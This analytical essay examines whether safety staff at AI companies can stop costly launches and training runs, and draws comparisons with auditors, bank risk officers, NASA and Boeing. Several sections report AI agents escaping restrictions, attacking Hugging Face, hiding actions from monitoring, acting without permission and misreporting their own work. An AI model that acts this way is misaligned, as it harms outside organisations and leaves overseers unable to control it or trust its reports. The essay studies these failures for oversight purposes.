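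*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers why employees might withhold information from an outside reviewer checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. Some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues. Others think that speaking up won't change anything, a problem that whistleblower law can't fix.

Money can also keep a whole group quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people became dishonest together when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. A tester who delays a launch affects her colleagues' wealth as well as her own, and she has to keep working with them.

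Employees may also worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements or creating evidence against their employer. If a report shows that the company knew about a danger and did little, someone the company harms could use the report to sue for negligence. A loyal employee might therefore phone a colleague about the problem instead of writing it down.

The evidence behind this analysis comes mostly from auditing and other industries, so it shows what could happen at AI companies but not how often it does. More encouragingly, Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

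They recommend interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover, and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest paying bonuses for compliance and penalising breaches, which could easily backfire. If everyone on a team loses money when a reviewer finds a breach, they all have a reason to hide breaches.

### What silence and departures can mean

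Safety staff who say nothing may be content or afraid. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff. At one, ten have a serious concern and half of them say so publicly. At the other, fifty have a serious concern but only one in ten of them dares to say so. Journalists would hear from five people at each company, although the second has five times as many worried staff.

An anonymous survey could distinguish between them if employees believed it was anonymous and the frightened ones answered. Field and colleagues' interviews are no substitute, because they included only seven employees of leading AI companies and were about AI that improves itself, not about objecting to a launch. A useful survey would ask safety staff whether they had held back an objection in the past year, and whether they knew anyone who had suffered for raising one. Comparing the answers with the number of objections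 on file would give a rough measure of how many objections staff withhold.

Departures are similarly ambiguous. They may show that people are free to leave and speak, but they can also leave behind a team that objects less. Suppose eight of a company's ten testers each object to one launch in ten, and the other two object to five in ten. Over ten launches, management hears 18 objections. If those two resign and the company replaces them with people like the other eight, management hears ten, even though nobody has changed their mind or come under pressure.

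None of the three resignations shows that this has happened. Coxon wasn't on a safety team, so his resignation couldn't have changed the make-up of one. Brundage and Sharma did work on safety, but whether selection followed depends on who, if anyone, took over their work.

Critics who leave can also add to scrutiny from outside. Brundage later proposed the system of independent audits for companies like his former employer. He can now publish what he likes, but he no longer has an employee's access, and those who still have it may be less inclined to object.

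## Whether safety teams have stopped costly decisions

A safety team's freedom to object achieves little if its objections never change what the company does. Companies readily take advice that is easy to follow, so the decisions that matter most are those where safety conflicted with speed and slowing down would have hurt the company.

Most of the public cases come from OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company or its partner Microsoft bypassed, hurried or overruled people checking OpenAI's models. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release within weeks. Safety findings contributed to all three decisions. But OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure each time, and no public account describes safety staff stopping executives who wanted to go ahead.

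### Launches that went ahead

Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, Microsoft released an early version in India without completing the required safety review. According to a New Yorker article quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's directors learned of the release by chance, when an employee asked Tasha McCauley, a director who was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored".

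Microsoft went ahead without waiting for a finding, so nobody had to soften one. Even completely independent reviewers would have failed to stop Microsoft unless it had been unable to run the model without their approval. The episode also supports Caputo's worry that directors know mainly what executives tell them.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's sources said. A member of the Preparedness team said the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was tight and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful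 for its teams.

This looks like subordination, since the testers lost time and gained nothing. The party matters because a tester who knows her colleagues have already planned it needs a very serious finding to justify cancelling it. She is likely not to mention a vague worry that another two weeks of testing might have settled.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning from some of its expert testers, according to its own review the following month. The testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear), so the testers had only an impression to offer against those results. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model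 was endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let problems like this block future launches even when it couldn't measure them precisely. The review didn't name who had overruled the testers. This case is more discouraging than a rushed flagship launch because OpenAI had little to lose by holding back one routine update for a week. But the testers seem to have been overruled because of data about what users liked, and nothing suggests that anyone pressured them to withdraw their doubts.

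### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the new policy, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

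The argument that careless companies will set the pace if only careful ones pause is coherent. But acting on it removes the commitment to pause when safety staff would most need it, because a company in a close race is under the most pressure to cut corners.

The change also makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the old policy, if she showed that the safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic had to pause or visibly break its commitment. Now she may also have to win an argument about how far behind competitors are, which executives will usually know more about than she does.

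It is hard to say how much protection disappeared, because Anthropic isn't known to have ever paused under the old pledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The pledge's removal also isn't good evidence of capture. Many people who worry about AI accept the reasoning for it, and a safety researcher could agree with it without getting anything in return.

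### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested OpenAI's oversight differently, because staff noticed signs of trouble well before it happened. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No known stop |
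| 27 June | An alert about activity that responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and restarted evaluations on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, which led them to the attack on Hugging Face | Began stopping the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

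The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so the on-call staff might have prevented the attack by stopping the run two weeks earlier. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel concluded that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

The advice of 27 June is the closest thing on record to safety responders allowing a danger to continue. It was more likely a failure to connect the facts than a concession to management, since halting one evaluation costs far less than delaying a launch. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not, according to OpenAI. Both groups were trying to protect the company.

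The run was also a safety test. OpenAI uses such evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is, and it had switched off some protections so that the results would reflect the model's full ability. Testers want their tests to finish, so a safety team can be a poor judge of when to stop its own work, even if it is unafraid to stop other teams' work.

OpenAI's best monitoring covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack, and says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Some of the people on call in June may therefore not have known whether the decision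 was theirs.

Somebody with the authority to stop the run needed to see all the warnings together and treat an unexplained escape as a reason to stop. Better protection for dissenters would have helped little, because nobody is known to have objected and been ignored.

### The finding on Astra

OpenAI responded very differently to the next warning, pausing internal work on its unreleased model Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On the night of 6 August, it had concluded from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The company announced its conclusion the next day in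 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the Critical rating. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

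OpenAI said the security work had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the value of whatever OpenAI would have trained in those two weeks. The lost training may well have been the largest cost.

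The restrictions also affected sales. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it was mostly postponing this income, but it still put a safety restriction ahead of something its sales staff wanted.

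Of the public cases, this is the best evidence that testers at OpenAI can affect an expensive decision. The company wrote the threshold into its framework in advance, its testers found that a model might have crossed it, and management slowed down before they were certain. Management could easily have asked for another month of tests and kept training in the meantime.

The pause is limited evidence of the testers' influence. OpenAI judged for itself that the new safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing Astra less than four weeks after the first announcement. Announcing that a model can break into well-defended systems is also a fairly effective way to advertise it to companies that want to defend theirs. And OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone in management argued against the pause, so it is unclear how hard the testers had to push for it.

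### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious security alert within 30 minutes. This gives them something close to stop authority, because they don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If the rule had applied in June, the responders would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue.

The rule may have had its first real test on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توقف تدريب أقوى نماذجها بعد اختراقه لحدوده* reports. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, relaying an article in Fortune, says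 that a mechanism meant to stop the training automatically had failed, so engineers had to stop it by hand.

The alert may not have been serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. If it was, staff missed the deadline by 1¾ to 2 hours. In July, according to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, stopped its own evaluations of an OpenAI model and contained some unauthorised activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute probably had an easier decision, because it had no expensive training run to interrupt.

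OpenAI responded much more impressively over the following days than in the first few hours. It abandoned the training of that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: its argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the incident showed that this was false. If OpenAI had wanted an excuse to continue, it could have pointed out that its monitoring had worked and that the agent had only contacted a chatbot.

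OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it attacked its own defences, repaired the weaknesses it found and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs.

A rule like this also depends on the alert arriving. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

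### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, their tests found that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission it needed. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell the truth about what it had done.

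Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off. A model that gives up too easily is annoying to use, but one that never gives up may take actions it isn't authorized to take in order to finish a task. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its instructions and reporting its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

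This specific reason came from the safety staff's own work. Outsiders didn't know the model deceived people, so they couldn't have demanded that OpenAI shelve it for that. The decision also counts in favour of integration, because Jain's teams had moved under the head of research in July, and two months later their findings kept a new model off the market.

However, shelving this model was probably easier than delaying Astra would have been. Customers could already use Astra, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement to an existing product, not leaving a gap for competitors to fill. Customers also dislike a model that falsely reports that it has finished a task, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve this one. The same would be true of any flaw that would quickly embarrass the company.

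*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for that decision. Praising OpenAI for it does mean accepting that the company could have released the model the next day.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic made a comparable decision in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and thezvi describes how Anthropic worked with leading cybersecurity companies to repair them instead of releasing the model to the public. In June, Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

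Anthropic gave up perhaps two months of ordinary sales by limiting the release of its best model, though it gained publicity and the goodwill of some important customers. It faced no scandal at the time like OpenAI's in July, so public embarrassment is a less plausible explanation for its caution. But it is unclear who first proposed the limited release. If Anthropic's executives wanted it from the start, the decision reflects well on them but does not show that safety staff could have imposed it.

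Anthropic also said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its staff had searched roughly 141,000 records of the company's evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They searched because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

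### What caused the stops

A case would be good evidence that safety staff had caused a stop if they had objected in writing, management had wanted to continue, and nobody outside the company had known about the problem. No public case meets all three conditions. For each stop at OpenAI, the table compares what staff had found with the outside pressure on the company at the time.

| What OpenAI stopped | What staff had found | Pressure from outside |
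|---|---|---|
| Access to a long-running model, disclosed on 20 July | Failures that its tests had missed | None known |
| Some training and Astra work, August | Possible Critical hacking ability | The Hugging Face attack and a public letter calling for slower development |
| Training and tool use, September | A gap in its internet restrictions | Disclosures about agents on government websites |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding its authority | The recent pause and an imminent meeting with President Trump |

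In the first case, the least famous and in some ways the most encouraging, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks that it had been trying out internally. Staff had seen the model fail in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, and the company kept access paused while it wrote better ones, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI published this a day before it admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so public anger about the attack can't explain the decision. But only a limited group was using the model, so OpenAI lost fairly little by pausing it.

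The causes of the August pause are harder to separate. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but agreed that the attack had made them more urgent. *Path to Astra* then described a two-week pause after the incident, which it presented as a chance to make training more secure. The attack was probably a major cause of the pause, with the finding on Astra giving OpenAI a second reason to keep some work on hold.

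Outsiders had also reached the conclusion about hacking before OpenAI did. In July, AI safety experts were saying that the attack showed that OpenAI's models were at the Critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. By August, it would have been awkward for the company to rate a more capable model below Critical.

Government pressure is a weaker explanation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests the company had already decided. But the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI had an interest in looking responsible. The same motive could have influenced the timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, which came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

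Legal risk may also have played a part. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could have broken the law by ignoring a Critical rating. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. OpenAI's reputation was probably worth much more to it than the fine.

A pause can also serve a company's wider aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the August announcement to call for ways to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Pausing first makes that request more credible, and OpenAI would benefit if its competitors then slowed down too.

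Most likely, safety staff supplied the reason for each stop, and outside pressure made it easier for management to accept. That is still an achievement for the staff, because without the tests on Astra, OpenAI could have improved its security and carried on training. But the GPT-4o cases from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the same finding might not have stopped anything when there was little outside pressure.

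### Directors and trustees

The people with the most formal power to stop a launch hardly appear in these accounts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI (2026), but the committee itself is not publicly known to have halted a release. When the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, in 2025 whether it had ever done so, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

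There is also no publicly known case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stopping a model or a training run. That is less surprising, since the trust works mainly by choosing directors. The removal of the pause pledge would have been a natural time for it to object, because the policy in force until then required the board to consult the trust about changes, though it didn't give the trust a veto.

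A committee that never uses its veto may still be effective, because executives who expect it to reject a badly tested model may not submit one. But outsiders would see much the same behavior from executives who expected the committee to approve whatever they sent it.

### Vetoes and concessions that nobody sees

The public record omits most of the evidence that would settle the question. When safety staff win an argument early enough, there is no cancelled launch to record. Their concessions also go unrecorded. If a tester agrees to describe a result as "moderate" when she thinks it is serious, both she and her manager have good reasons not to mention it.

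Companies announce some of the disputes that safety staff win, and journalists uncover some of the ones they lose. Suppose safety staff win six of ten disputes at one company and two of ten at another. If the public hears about one win and one loss at each, the two companies will appear to have the same record.

The Hugging Face attack may have involved a hidden concession. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at the High level, one step below Critical. It gave no rating for the internal research model that did most of the damage. If a tester had argued in June that this model was already Critical and then given way, the public would not know. It is just as possible that nobody raised the question.

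Companies could publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, the measure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer, without revealing anything sensitive about their models. OpenAI could start with its 30-minute rule and report how many serious alerts its staff have received since August, how many led to a pause, and how often a run continued past the deadline.

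## What other industries show about captured oversight

Outsiders can't count the findings that an AI company's safety staff have softened. In some other industries, researchers have come close to doing this by sending a second inspector to measure the same thing, or by giving auditors identical accounts and telling them they work for different people. Official inquiries have also examined two aerospace organisations after fatal accidents. Few of the overseers in these cases did work much like an AI safety team's, so applying each result to OpenAI or Anthropic requires some care.

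### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hire and pay. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out properly at a textile factory, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

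Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants around two large cities and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
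3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. The rechecks found that 59% of the plants were above it. Auditors were especially likely to report readings slightly below the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

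| Plants | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system. So the improvement in reporting didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for people who want to change a safety team's position while keeping its members.

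The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit, so honest reports changed what a plant did only if somebody was likely to act on them.

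### Why the package can't be taken apart

A regulator could adopt any combination of the four changes, which makes 16 possible systems. The experiment tested only the old system, the full package and, in the first year, the package without the accuracy bonus, so it can't show how much any one change contributed.

If the rechecks alone caused the experiment's results, then copying only the pool of money for AI evaluators would achieve nothing. Or each change might do little alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whoever pays the fee, and an auditor whom nobody rechecks can take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues believe that the changes support one another, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

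Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so the jump could have had some other cause. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

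The Gujarat auditors were outsiders whom plants could replace, so they resemble AI companies' outside evaluators more than the companies' own staff. Their case is good evidence that how a company chooses and pays outside evaluators can corrupt their reports, and that a better arrangement can largely fix this. It is weaker evidence for pooled funding, which was only one part of the arrangement.

### How a role bends professional judgment

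Many auditors in Gujarat must have known that their numbers were false. A safety researcher is more likely to make an honest judgment that favors the company. Moore and colleagues studied this kind of bias in their 2010 experiments.

In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, although nobody had a real client or stood to earn anything from a particular answer. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form told them that the study was about bias. But when Moore and colleagues asked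 for the auditors' own valuations, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each adviser then gave a private valuation, with a bonus for coming close to that of a panel of experts, who had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were about $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

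Private valuations did not differ significantly among advisers who received a flat fee, those who received a share of the client's gains, and those who could hope for future business. In a third experiment, whether advisers had chatted with their client or never met them also made no significant difference. Both experiments could have missed a moderate effect, because each had only 56 advisers spread over six groups. A few minutes of conversation is also a poor proxy for years of working in the same building.

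Still, even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their client. This suggests that a tester at an AI company could keep much of her bias even without a launch bonus or shares, because she would still be working for the people who want to launch. New incentives did change reports a great deal in Gujarat, but the auditors there no longer owed their jobs to the plant, and somebody could prove them wrong.

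### Auditors who expect to become managers

*The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that more than half of companies with an internal audit department use it as a training ground for management. They hire auditors they plan to promote into management, or send promising employees through audit for a short time. Such an auditor may soon work for the person she is auditing.

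Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charge these companies higher fees. In an experiment to find out why, external auditors rated such internal auditors as less objective but no less competent. These findings show how external auditors view the arrangement, but not whether the internal auditors really did go easier on management.

*An Experimental Investigation* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing that. The 79 experienced internal auditors in the experiment made more favourable investment recommendations when their department was a training ground. Their risk assessments also leaned towards management's wishes when they reported to senior management instead of the board's audit committee, which supports giving reviewers a reporting line to the board. However, the auditors unexpectedly gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than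 to management, so reporting to the board doesn't reliably make people blunter.

A replication of a related study, *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, also counts against using internal audit as a training ground for managers. It found that managers were perceived as less likely to manipulate earnings where audit was not a route into management, though the effect depended on how often the auditors checked.

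People at AI companies move between safety and other research, as Aleksander Madry did at OpenAI, though the companies don't describe safety work as a training ground. His move isn't evidence that anybody softened a report, but a tester who hopes to train models has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who train them.

A company could make testers wait a year before they move into development. The rule would remove some of the temptation, but it would also deter ambitious researchers, who may be the testers that developers respect most. Rotation can also be useful, because managers may listen more carefully to someone who will soon be one of them.

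### Risk officers at American banks

Banks offer more direct evidence on whether internal overseers change what a company does. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some American banks gave their risk managers far more standing than others did. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest listed banks on factors such as whether they had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis.

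Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 2000 to 2008. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk (how badly its shares did on the market's worst days) was 0.62 standard deviations lower the following year. The 2013 journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covered 1995 to 2010 and again linked higher scores to lower tail risk.

The link between a well-paid risk officer and safer lending may not be causal. A cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and also avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case its caution explains both. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks. But if a nervous chief executive took over in 2004, doubled the risk officer's pay and sold the mortgages, this comparison would wrongly credit the officer with the drop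 in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli used older data on each bank to allow for such changes, and the link survived, though this method rests on statistical assumptions that are hard to verify.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made a cleaner test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. The committees had no effect on risk, and there was weak evidence that the officers increased it.

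The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that either risk committees or chief risk officers affected bank risk. The result for officers is less certain because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) say in a summary of the work, too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for one of their two tests.

These findings can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing risk managers had, while the later study recorded whether the post existed. A bank can obey the law by giving the title to someone nobody listens to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took on more risk after hiring a chief risk officer. They called this moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless. A later study of American banks, *Risk governance*,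 is more favourable to formal rules. It found that banks performed significantly better when their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept, but this is again an association.

The ratings by Stelling and colleagues give an AI company credit for having a risk officer or a board risk committee, but the bank research on Dodd-Frank suggests that neither achieves much by itself. It would be more informative to know whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, can win an argument with the chief executive. Moral licensing is also an uncomfortable possibility for people who join a company to make it safer, because an admired safety team might make executives more willing to take risks.

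### NASA and the Columbia disaster

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers didn't get them.

That August, the official inquiry by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but hadn't provided an independent challenge. It blamed this partly on the safety organisation's dependence on the shuttle programme for resources. Pressure over cost and schedule could then influence safety discussions without anybody intending it. Critics of AI companies fear almost exactly this kind of implicit dependence.

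The board called for an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. An AI company could copy this by setting up a group outside its research division, with its own budget and the sole right to decide whether a model that misses a safety threshold may still launch.

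The inquiry is detailed evidence, but it covers a single organisation, and the investigators already knew the outcome. They couldn't compare NASA with an otherwise identical agency whose safety staff had their own funding. Some of the failure also came simply from engineers being subordinate to managers, who could decline to get the pictures however much the engineers wanted them.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a more independent safety organisation. The Columbia board later judged that NASA's response fell short. One lesson for AI companies is that somebody needs to check, years later, on reforms made in the months after a disaster.

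### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Boeing's case is the closest to an AI safety team because the overseers were company employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' engineers do much of the work of certifying aircraft. Boeing's engineers judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules, but Boeing manages them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020) cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

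The survey asked about perceptions, so it can't show how many engineers gave in to pressure. Some may have felt it and refused to sign. The survey also had no comparison group of engineers doing the same job inside the FAA. But the figures show that formal authority isn't enough to make people feel safe. These engineers could withhold a finding that a design met the law, which is more than most AI testers can do, and many still felt pressure.

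Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say over who does this work and by banning managers from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel set up by the FAA found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and improved its reporting line, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. Some remained, particularly through pay, which Boeing still controlled, and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

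### How far the comparisons hold

Agreed standards make capture much easier to detect. Gujarat had a known limit for particulate matter of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second inspector could expose an auditor's false reading. AI companies largely write their own limits, and experts can disagree about whether a model has exceeded one. Outsiders could still recheck some safety tests. If testers report that a model broke into 12 of 100 practice networks, an outside team could rerun a random 20 of the attempts and compare the results. They couldn't check the judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable in the same way. For that judgment, the accountants in Moore and colleagues' experiment are a better guide than the Gujarat auditors, and their results suggest that the bias would be smaller, sincere and very hard to prove in any one case.

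Overseers in several of these industries also had legal powers. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. The fines under California's SB 53 are small, so an AI tester's own managers mostly decide what consequences her report has. Greater independence might therefore make testers' reports franker without changing what the company launches, much as the moderately dirty plants in Gujarat kept polluting after their auditors became more honest.

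The shortage of AI safety expertise has mixed effects on oversight. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted the new work than the experiment could use, so it was easy to do without a bad one. There are too few qualified AI evaluators to do the same. But the shortage probably also gives a well-known safety researcher less to fear from her employer than a Boeing engineer had.

AI safety staff are worse placed than most of these overseers in one respect, because they often build what they review. Studies of outside auditors probably understate the bias of staff who assess their own safeguards, though they may be about right for testers who had no part in building the model.

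None of this research measures the exchange that people suspect at AI companies. A pollution auditor doesn't need the factory's machines for his own research, so the factory has nothing comparable to offer him. NASA's safety staff are the closest case because they relied on the shuttle programme for resources, but the Columbia inquiry couldn't determine how many more objections they would have raised with a separate budget. Nobody knows, in these industries or in AI, how large the penalty is that the team lead feared when she kept seven of her ten concerns to herself.
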